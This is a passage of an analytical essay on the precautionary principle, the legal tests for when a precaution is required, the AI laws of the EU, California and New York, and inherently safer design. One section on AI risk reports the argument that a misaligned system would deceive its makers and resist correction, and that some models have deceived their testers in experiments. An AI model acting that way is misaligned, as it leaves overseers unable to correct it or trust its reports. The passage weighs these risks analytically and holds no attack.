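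Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require much more. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues propose that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to public health or the environment globally unless it is nearly certain to be safe. Whoever proposes the action bears the burden of proof. The paper applies this rule to genetically modified crops.

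Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against unproven risks forbids all of them. Planting a modified crop might damage an ecosystem, but banning it might deprive very poor people of cheap food. Taleb and his colleagues partly avoid this objection because their rule covers only global harm, and a local food shortage would not trigger it. The objection still applies when both allowing and banning something could lead to a global disaster. For example, a laboratory technique might start a pandemic, but it might also provide the vaccine that stops one.

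Sunstein does not reject precaution altogether, and for catastrophic harms with unknown probabilities he is willing in some cases to use the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two gambles. One ends with either $100 or being shot, and the other with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the second gamble seems sensible, because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot. Gardiner, who draws on John Rawls, recommends the rule only when people care little about the gains they would give up, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the threat is realistic.

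Sunstein objects that these conditions make the rule trivial. Of course people should pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe, but real precautions usually cost far more. He also shows how the rule can go wrong. Suppose that, compared with a ban, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin favours the ban, which would be foolish if society can easily absorb the loss. A society that spent heavily on every catastrophe with an unknown probability could also run out of money for serious dangers that have a 90% chance of happening.

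Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Often they can answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. The case for precaution is strongest when one option has a far worse possible outcome than the other, the gains are similar, and people lose little by avoiding the worst outcome. Safety measures that keep most of a technology's benefits nearly fit this description by definition. Sunstein is right that the principle is hard to dispute in such cases, but people can still fail to carry out an obvious duty, and it takes work to find out which measures let them lose so little.

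### Catastrophes that anyone can imagine

The philosopher Neil Manson raised a different objection in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Suppose the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. Anyone can imagine a way for the remedy to cause a catastrophe too. A treaty to cut emissions might cause a depression, which might cause unrest, which might end in nuclear war. The principle would then require people both to sign the treaty and to refuse to sign it.

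Manson compares this with a familiar problem for Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The problem is that another god might punish them for that belief. If bare possibilities count as reasons, they can be found for and against any choice.

Most such stories fail Shue's condition of threshold likelihood. Each step from an emissions treaty to nuclear war is possible, but nobody has a well-established theory that connects them all, and nobody has observed emissions cuts creating the conditions for such a war. If someone did have that evidence, Shue's conditions would not require the treaty, because a remedy that might well cause a nuclear war has an excessive cost.

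This answer leaves a gap. Shue insists that an unknown probability need not be small, and that is just as true of dangers whose mechanism nobody understands. An entirely new technology might be dangerous in ways that no existing theory covers. If a technology fails Shue's test, this argument does not establish a duty to act, but the failure is no evidence that the technology is safe.

In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) uses the comparison with Pascal to criticize people who want to give priority to preventing human extinction. He asks why they don't attend mass, just to be sure, if a tiny chance of an enormous loss justifies great efforts. Olle Häggström had replied that the evidence for such dangers is better than the evidence for any particular account of hell. Munthe answers that these people worry about extinction mainly because the loss would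 be so large, so they can't dismiss another enormous loss merely because it is uncertain. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies only on the size of the loss, but it has less force against Shue, who already counts evidence of a mechanism as part of the reason to act.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simpler way to exclude far-fetched dangers is to ignore any below a minimum probability. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) shows that American regulators often do this. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency must consider stricter limits on a cancer-causing pollutant if it adds more than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal for people living near a reactor amounts to a one-in-two-million yearly risk of prompt death from an accident. Engineers who plan for floods often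 use the "100-year flood", a flood size with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year.

Adler argues that perfectly rational officials with perfect motives would not set a minimum probability below which they ignore a risk. If 300 million people each faced an extra one-in-a-million risk of cancer, about 300 of them would get cancer as a result, and it is hard to see why officials should ignore those cases. He allows that real officials have limited time and may need shortcuts, but says that nobody has a good way to tell which shortcuts are justified. A minimum probability is even harder to defend for extinction, because even a tiny chance of it means a large expected loss of life.

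A minimum probability is also useless when nobody knows how probable the danger is, because there is no figure to compare with it. Shue's threshold avoids this problem by setting a minimum standard for evidence instead. Munthe doubts that this settles much, because he argues that people must decide how much time and money to spend investigating possible dangers before they can decide how good the evidence must be, and the standard was supposed to answer that first question.

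### Rules that put avoiding catastrophe first

Philosophers have also tried to write the precautionary principle as an exact rule for choosing between policies. A rule that always gave priority to avoiding catastrophe would forbid even the tiniest extra risk of it, whatever the benefit, and few people want that. H. Orri Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, points out that most people welcome AI research despite warnings about catastrophe, because they hope for fewer road deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses. The rule must therefore allow some trade-offs. It could ignore small differences in the risk of catastrophe, or risks below some minimum. Building on work by Martin Peterson, Stefánsson proves that both versions have problems.

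A rule for choosing between policies might ignore differences in risk of less than one percentage point. Suppose three policies carry a 2%, 2.6% and 3.2% risk of catastrophe, and the riskier ones have greater ordinary benefits. The rule ranks the 2.6% policy above the 2% policy, because the difference in risk is too small to count and the benefits are greater. It ranks the 3.2% policy above the 2.6% policy for the same reason. But it ranks the 2% policy above the 3.2% policy, because their risks differ by more than a point. Whichever of the three a government chooses, the rule ranks another above it.

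A rule that ignores any risk of catastrophe below one in 1,000 has the same problem as the judge's 5% limit in Huemer's example. If ten chemicals each have an independent one-in-2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the rule lets a regulator approve them one at a time but not as a set, because together they carry a risk of about one in 200. She could avoid this conflict only by assessing together all the products she will ever consider.

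These results do not depend on exact figures. Stefánsson needs only judgments that one option is more likely to end in catastrophe than another, and the assumption that a large enough ordinary benefit can make up for some increase in that risk. Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected to Peterson's earlier proofs, arguing that people often can't make such judgments and may be unable to weigh a catastrophe against ordinary goods. Rush Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extended the proofs to cases where people can't compare some of the likelihoods or some of the values, which makes the results harder to reject on these grounds.

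Another response is to accept the strict priority. Paul Bartha, Daniel Steel and their colleague DesRoches defend a rule on which people choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and use ordinary benefits only to break ties. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, tests this rule on a government deciding whether to order a lockdown. Suppose the government counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999, and the economic gain from staying open is large enough to justify that. Then its least reliable adviser predicts 10,000. Since there is some chance that he is right, under the rule no economic gain could now justify staying open, yet one extra patient cannot matter that much. If the government instead makes the threshold for catastrophe vague,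 the rule either ranks the options in a circle, so that each is worse than another, or forbids every option.

A sharp line is easier to defend for extinction, which either happens or doesn't. But almost any two policies differ at least slightly in their effect on the chance of extinction, so if preventing it took strict priority, ordinary benefits would hardly ever affect the choice between them. Stefánsson accepts that strict priority may still work better in practice than a calculation based on made-up probabilities.

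Shue avoids strict priority because he holds that the duty ends when the cost is excessive. He therefore needs to explain when a cost is excessive, and he admits that more needs to be said about this.

### The price of precaution

Munthe calls everything people give up for the sake of caution the "price of precaution". It includes the money they spend, any new risks they create while investigating, and the benefits they delay. He worries that the threat of extinction seems to justify any sacrifice. However much people have already spent on studying or preventing it, the stakes are so high that spending more always looks better than stopping. He compares each such danger to a black hole that swallows every other good project.

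One of his suggestions is to look for an option that is good enough. Suppose a company has developed a crop that needs less pesticide but might harm wildlife. It could sell the crop at once, never sell it, or first study its effects for one to eight years. If five years of study would be good enough, selling sooner is irresponsible, and studying for longer is hard to justify because farmers keep spraying in the meantime. How much testing is enough depends on what people already have. Patients with no treatment for a serious disease should accept a less thoroughly tested drug than patients who already have a decent treatment.

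It is hard to say what counts as good enough. The middle of the available range won't work as a standard. If people already live to 300 and a risky drug might take them to 400, every option is more than good enough, but if the choice is between living to 30, 40 or 50, none is. When one possible outcome is extinction, even a compromise might require sacrificing everything. Munthe therefore prefers a fixed standard, though he doesn't claim to have found one.

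His other suggestion, which is more practical and which he thinks slightly more promising, is that people should decide in advance when a precaution will end. People are reluctant to start a project with no limit, and once they have started one they tend to find reasons to continue. A preset limit helps with both problems, and it can be somewhat arbitrary as long as it is reasonably well placed. A minimum share of the benefits to be kept could serve as such a limit. If a research institute decides that its precautions together must leave at least 90% of the expected benefits, it can act on that figure even though nobody can prove that 89% would be wrong, and the limit keeps it from giving up its whole programme over a single fear.

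### The proactionary principle

Max More, who had attacked relinquishment in 2000, later proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. He starts from the freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. Under his principle, regulators should count the benefits lost through a restriction as fully as the harm it prevents. They should treat natural dangers the same as man-made ones, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is severe and significantly probable, and keep it as narrow as they can while still making it effective.

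Much of More's principle is sound. When a harmful drug reaches the market, its victims are easy to find, while people who die because a good drug arrived late usually never know that it could have saved them. Officials who fear blame will therefore worry more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying a good one, and the principle corrects for that. More also prefers narrow restrictions, which preserve more of a technology's benefits than broad ones do.

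The principle is weakest where a mistake would be final. Putting proven threats first works well when people can learn from an accident and repair the damage, as they have with aircraft and medicines, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. And when the probability is unknown, nobody can show that it is significant, so under this burden of proof the technology goes ahead. Taleb and his colleagues have the reverse problem, because under their rule the same ignorance means it has to stop.

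Shue's conditions fall between the two. People who call for a precaution must show evidence of a mechanism for the harm and evidence that the conditions for it are building up, but they need not estimate its probability. A supporter of More's principle could accept this evidence as the proof a restriction requires, at least for dangers that would leave no second chance.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

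The feared outcomes of advanced AI include human extinction. Stopping all AI development would sacrifice enormous benefits, whereas some restrictions on particular uses would sacrifice very little. People disagree most about how likely a danger must be to justify a safety measure, and the answer may differ from one danger to another.

One fear is that someone will use an AI model to help make a deadly virus. Biologists understand how a virus spreads and kills, and the 1918 influenza showed how deadly one can be. The danger is growing if models are giving people more and more of the expertise needed to make a virus. Researchers can test whether this is happening, for instance by comparing how well novices do laboratory tasks with and without a model's help.

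Another fear is that people will lose control of AI systems. Those who take it seriously argue that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better at it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. If its goal differs from what its makers intended, it has a reason to deceive them and resist correction. They add that developers are building more capable systems and supervising them less, and that some models have already deceived their testers in experiments.

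Bronwyn Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, doubts that anyone understands such mechanisms well enough. She argues that the effects of generative AI are highly uncertain because both the technology and the societies that use it are complex and constantly changing. In her view, rules designed for known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and some harm is inevitable while people learn. She prefers rules for particular uses to general ones. If she is right about a given danger, it fails Shue's test. But her argument is strongest for harms that nobody foresees, and people already foresee the danger of an engineered virus. A reader can agree with her about the unforeseen effects of chatbots and still think that threshold likelihood holds for biological weapons.

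Loss of control is harder to judge because no AI system has ever taken control from humanity, whereas climate scientists can study ice sheets that melted in the distant past. But a mechanism can be well understood without past cases, and requiring them would exclude every unprecedented catastrophe until it was too late. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion before 1945, yet physicists understood the mechanism because they had measured its separate steps in the laboratory. Loss of control can be judged in a similar way, by how well experiments support each step from a misdirected goal to deception, and from deception to a loss of control that people could not reverse. Evidence that models sometimes deceive their testers supports an early step. It gives much less support to the last step, which also depends on how well people could detect and stop such a system.

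Sunstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable where the danger is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Shue's advice to look for a shared condition is also useful here, but the choice of condition matters. All the AI disasters require a powerful AI system, but blocking that condition would mean giving up most of the benefits. Blocking a narrower condition may sacrifice much less. For example, someone who designs a virus with a model's help usually still needs a company to manufacture the DNA, and the company can check the order before shipping it.

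## Legal tests for when a precaution is required

Courts and safety regulators rule on actual cases, so they have to decide when a precaution costs too much. They have developed several tests for this, and some require far more spending than others to remove the same risk.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. A precaution costing $2 million a year would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $5 million a year (0.05% of $10 billion).

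### Negligence

Under the law of negligence, people must pay for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would. The best-known attempt to define reasonable care followed an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. The *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke away from its pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

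In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that a barge's owner was partly to blame for its sinking and had to bear a third of the loss. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B), and that the owner is liable if B < PL. He put no figures on these, but he thought it fair to require someone on board during working hours because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and accidents were to be expected.

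Taken literally, PL is the whole expected loss, which is $10 million a year for the chemical plant. The owner would have to buy a $7 million precaution even if it removed only $5 million of expected harm. Economists therefore apply the formula at the margin, comparing the cost of each precaution with the harm it removes. On this reading, the owner is negligent for omitting the $2 million precaution but not the $7 million one.

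Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, considers a railway whose sparks have a 50% chance each year of starting a crop fire that does $200,000 of damage. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 a year and lower the chance to 30%, which reduces the expected damage by $40,000, so the railway must fit them. Electric trains would prevent every fire and save $100,000 but cost $200,000, so the railway may keep its steam engines.

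The burden includes benefits that the railway gives up. In another version, electrification costs only $35,000 and also lowers the chance of fire to 30%, but it drives away steam enthusiasts whose tickets bring in $210,000 of profit. Electrification then costs $245,000 in total, far more than the $40,000 it saves. However, Pandya counts only costs to the defendant. If a safety measure delays a drug that would have earned its maker little but helped many patients, the burden leaves out most of that loss.

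Precautions can also pass the test together when each would fail it alone. Suppose the spark arresters cost $50,000 and save $40,000, while a water tank for putting out fires costs $15,000 and saves $12,500. Neither is worth buying by itself. But if using both would save $89,500, the railway is negligent unless it buys both for $65,000.

It is doubtful that courts often reason this way. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, argues that legal academics invented the test of weighing total risks against total benefits, and that it matches neither what courts do nor what ordinary people mean by negligence. Judges usually ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, without explaining the formula. The formula is best understood as a minimum standard, because a company that omits a precaution costing less than half of the harm it prevents will struggle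 to call itself careful under any test.

### A safer design

When a product injures someone, American courts often ask whether its maker could have designed it more safely. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* quotes the test from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks and its omission makes the product not reasonably safe. Suppose the plant's precaution is an automatic valve that the reactor's manufacturer could have fitted. Someone injured in an accident would have a strong case, because the valve would have cost $2 million and prevented $5 million of harm.

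This test will usually give the same result as Hand's, because courts weigh the costs and benefits of the alternative. But the claimant must identify a particular design, so better training for the plant's workers would not count. If the only way to remove a danger is to stop selling the product, the claimant normally has no alternative to offer, although Henderson and Twerski explain in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that the requirement applies in most cases but not all. The test is well suited to benefit-preserving measures because the alternative is a version of the product that does the same job with less danger.

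Under an older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of the American states have dropped or restricted that test. The newer rule is not universal either, and the Pennsylvania courts have declined to adopt it. The older test could be stricter for catastrophes, because no ordinary buyer expects a reactor to cause a $10 billion disaster, however expensive a safer reactor would be. But it could be useless for a new technology, because ordinary people may not know what to expect of it.

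Courts can also compare costs and risks for each person instead of adding them up. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* describes a claimant, Calles, who argued that a cigarette lighter should have been childproof. Childproofing would have cost each buyer a few cents more, while the expected loss to a buyer with small children was far larger. This comparison can favour a precaution even if most buyers have no children and the total cost exceeds the total benefit.

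### Gross disproportion

British employers have a heavier duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires them to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which an unsupported section of an underground mine road collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Board objected to the cost of supporting all such roads, but the Court of Appeal looked at the danger and the cost for the road in question. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may omit the precaution only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

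The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. It has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Its guidance cites figures from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the suggested ratio of cost to benefit was up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. At a ratio of ten, the owner of the chemical plant would have to spend up to $50 million a year to remove $5 million of expected harm.

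The regulator also treats some risks as intolerable whatever it costs to reduce them. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people should have at most a 1-in-5,000 chance each year. If the accident at the chemical plant could kill that many, the precaution would not be enough, because it would leave a 1-in-2,000 chance. The owner would have to take further measures or close the plant.

The burden of proof matters as much as the multiple. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant took too little care, which is hard if nobody knows how likely the accident was. Under the British Act, the employer must show that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so not knowing the odds weakens the employer's defence.

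### As much safety as the activity can bear

Some American statutes go further and require precautions regardless of whether the benefits outweigh the costs. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) describes the feasibility standard, which requires people to reduce every significant risk as far as they can without endangering the long-term survival of the activity that creates it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies this standard to toxic substances in American workplaces.

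OSHA must first find that the risk is significant. In a 1980 case about benzene, Justice John Paul Stevens of the Supreme Court wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol vapour significant.

OSHA asks what engineers could achieve if they tried hard, even if no factory has achieved it yet. A court upheld OSHA's limit on coke oven fumes although the most modern ovens met it only a third of the time.

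Finally, OSHA checks whether the industry can afford the rule. A rule may bankrupt companies that have fallen behind on safety, but it must not threaten the industry as a whole. OSHA generally considers a rule affordable if it costs less than 1% of an industry's revenue, because changes in fuel prices and rents often shift costs by that much in a year. It rejected one strict exposure limit for electroplating because the cost, 2.7% of the industry's revenue, equaled 65% of its profits.

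An economist would object that money spent beyond Hand's limit would do more good elsewhere. The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue that no moral theory justifies the feasibility standard. The standard also, oddly, requires a rich industry to spend more to save a worker's life than a poor one. Keating replies in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that death and serious injury take away abilities people need for almost anything they might want to do, while few benefits add anything comparable. Like Hansson, he objects to adding up gains and losses that fall on different people.

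Waisman (2014), in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, tries to keep Keating's concern for individuals while limiting what individuals can demand. In one example, a city of five million people is building a bridge. Safety nets would cost $10 million and reduce the expected deaths among its 2,000 workers from two to one. If a life is worth $5 million, Hand's formula doesn't require the nets. But the nets would cost each resident only $2 and reduce each worker's risk of death by 1 in 2,000, which is worth $2,500 at the same value of life. Waisman would require the city to keep buying safety until the next measure would burden each payer more than it helped each person at risk, or would threaten the survival of the activity.

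The strictest standard, which Keating calls the safe-level standard, leaves out cost. Under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, pesticide residues on food must be low enough to give a reasonable certainty of no harm, with an extra margin of safety for children. If farmers cannot meet the limit for a pesticide, they have to stop using it on food.

### The same precaution at three prices

All these tests require the $2 million precaution, but they give different answers when the same reduction in risk costs more. Suppose the plant's owner has $10 billion in yearly revenue and $1 billion in profit, typical of its industry, and the risk is significant both before and after the precaution.

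| Test | $2 million | $8 million | $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand's formula | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Reasonable alternative design | Required | Probably not required | Not required |
| Gross disproportion, at a multiple of ten | Required | Required | Not required |
| Feasibility | Required | Required | Required |
| Safe level | Required | Required | Required |

At $60 million, the precaution costs twelve times the harm it prevents, which is more than even the highest British multiple allows. But the cost is only 0.6% of the industry's revenue and 6% of its profit, so the industry can afford it.

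This ranking can change when the risk of a catastrophe is spread over many people. Suppose the $10 billion loss consists of 1,000 deaths, each valued at $10 million. If the victims are the plant's 1,000 neighbours, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying each year, which is significant by Justice Stevens's standard. If the victims could be any 1,000 of ten million people, each person's chance is only one in ten million. A regulator who judged significance person by person might require nothing, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. Hand's formula would still require the $2 million precaution, because it adds up the losses. The feasibility standard grew out of dangers that fall heavily on a few workers, and regulators would need to measure significance differently to apply it to a danger that everybody shares.

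### When nobody can pay for the disaster

Hand's formula influences companies mainly through the threat of damages, and that threat depends on what a company can pay. Suppose a smaller company with $1 billion in assets runs the same plant. If it omits the $2 million precaution, it has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing everything in court, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. If it takes the precaution, it isn't negligent and owes nothing, but the precaution costs more than the expected loss, so the company saves money by breaking the law. Damages alone give a company enough reason to take this precaution only if it has more than $2 billion to lose.

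Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer could pay damages that exceed the company's assets and could require the company to take the precaution. But a large enough loss could exceed the insurer's assets too.

In most American states, damages for a death also exclude the value of the life to the person who lost it, and cover only such things as the family's lost income. Keating concludes in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* that the threat of damages is weakest for the harms people most want to prevent. He recommends direct regulation, because legislators can require strict precautions before anyone is hurt.

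Once the plant's owner has taken the precaution, a 1-in-2,000 chance of a $10 billion loss remains each year. Under the negligence rule, the victims would bear that loss even if the owner could pay for it. In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil criticizes Hand's formula as a test of liability. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, would make the owner responsible for the remaining $5 million of expected harm a year. But victims could still collect only what the owner has.

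### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

If damages can't prevent a catastrophe, governments have to act beforehand. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges them to do so for AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
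2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty about a grave threat does not excuse a state from acting.
3. Many experts believe that AI might cause human extinction, although they disagree about how likely that is.
4. So states must regulate the development of AI.

The first premise has good support. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that a state can violate the right to life by ignoring a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, it considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to license and supervise dangerous activities, in cases about a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes. A state can also be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad,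 which matters because a few countries host most of the leading AI companies.

The second premise is much weaker. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law. Some scholars apply the principle only to the environment, and the Human Rights Committee endorsed it there. In cases about protecting particular people, the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate" risk to life, which is hard to show for a future AI system. The argument is a reasonable extension of existing law, but a court could reject it.

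The duty would fall on states, because human rights law does not yet bind companies directly. Druzin and colleagues do not specify what the regulations should contain, so a government that accepted their argument would still have to choose between a test like Hand's formula and a stricter one.

### What AI laws require

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws about the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, the EU's and California's rules are in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

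The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. Their providers must document how they built a model, give information to businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of such models must also test them, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

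The duty to "mitigate" risk doesn't specify how much risk may remain. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 partly addresses this by requiring companies that sign it to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and barring them from releasing a model that exceeds it. But each company proposes its own level, so the code does not impose a common standard like gross disproportion.

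California nearly adopted a negligence standard for catastrophic AI risks. SB 1047 would have required developers to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). It also lacks the independent audits that SB 1047 would have required, although its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, expects they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

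SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most duties on large developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the duties. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, but private citizens can't sue over a missing plan or report.

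New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with a new state office. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November 2026 the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law, which also takes effect in January 2027, adds a requirement for independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 discourages such state laws in favour of a single national policy.

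None of the three state laws sets a common limit on how much risk a developer may leave in place. A large Californian developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it may satisfy SB 53 even if it omits a precaution that Hand's formula would require. People harmed by the omission could still sue for negligence, and the published plans and risk reports would help them show what the developer knew.

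Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose a much stricter rule. Regulators would set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, such as 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from biological weapons made with AI, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. They compare this with nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that a core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. Those designers can calculate this figure from the known failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable records, so a regulator who insisted on a reliable figure today would probably have to refuse permission. A regulator who accepted rougher evidence, such as tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, could allow more use but would be less certain that the risk was below the limit.

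## Finding measures that remove the danger and keep the use

Someone who says that a precaution is a duty has to name the precaution, just as someone who sues over a defective product usually has to name a safer design. One way to find such a precaution is to ask which feature of a technology makes it dangerous, which makes it useful, and whether people can keep the useful feature without the dangerous one.

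Matches are a simple example. Many nineteenth-century matches lit easily because their heads contained white phosphorus, which also poisoned the workers who made the matches and destroyed their jaws. Buyers only wanted a match that lit when struck, and in 1898 two French chemists found a phosphorus compound that did this without the poison. In 1906 several European countries signed a treaty banning white phosphorus from matches, and people continued to light their stoves with matches.

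Most dangers are harder to remove, so it helps to go through the possible measures in a fixed order. Suppose a waterworks disinfects drinking water with chlorine gas, and a large leak could kill people nearby. There are four kinds of measure to consider:

1. Removal or substitution: the managers replace the gas with bleach, which also disinfects water but doesn't drift through a town as a cloud.
2. Containment: they keep the gas in a sealed building.
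3. Screening: the gas company checks who its customers are before it sells to them.
4. Order of development: the government pays for better leak detectors before it allows anyone to build larger tanks.

The measures at the top of the list depend least on how people behave later. Bleach is safer than chlorine gas even if a guard falls asleep, whereas a sealed building protects the town only while someone maintains it. Screening can fail if one careless company sells to anybody. Changing the order of development requires governments to predict which technologies will be dangerous, often years ahead. A search should therefore start at the top, as Washington's main sewage works did when it replaced its chlorine gas with bleach within weeks of the terrorist attacks of September 2001. But removing the hazard isn't always possible, because it is sometimes what people want from the technology.

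### Designing the hazard out

Chemical engineers call the first approach inherently safer design. Trevor Kletz, who worked for the British company ICI, set it out in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He advised companies to eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2012).

Kletz was responding to an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, that killed 28 people in 1974. A temporary pipe had failed and released a cloud of flammable cyclohexane. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, agree that the badly engineered pipe was the main cause, but point out that the accident would have done much less harm if the plant had held less flammable material, if the cyclohexane had not been hotter than its normal boiling point, or if the control room had been further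 away. A smaller stock would have limited the damage from any leak, including ones nobody had foreseen, while a better pipe would have prevented only this one.

AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* lists four ways to design out a hazard. Engineers can minimize the amount of a dangerous substance, substitute a safer one, moderate the conditions in which they use it, or simplify the plant so less can go wrong. Alfred Nobel applied the same idea in 1867, before it had a name, when he made nitroglycerine safer to handle by soaking it into an inert material. The resulting dynamite could still break rock.

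In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The gas came from a tank of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical that the plant made and used to produce pesticide. Storing the chemical was convenient but not essential, according to Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety*. If the plant had used it as fast as it made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of about a hundred tons from a tank. The plant could therefore have avoided the risk of such a large leak and still made the pesticide. Within a year, many companies had reduced or eliminated similar stocks.

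Those companies lost some convenience, because without a stock between stages, a fault in one part of a plant can quickly stop the rest. But holding less material also allows smaller equipment, which is often cheaper. NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, describes a later process that does the same job as the Flixborough reactors with far less hot cyclohexane. When a safer design also saves money, both costs on the right-hand side of the inequality can be zero or negative, in which case any reduction in risk justifies the design. Companies may miss such designs because they ask how to store a chemical safely before asking whether they need to store it.

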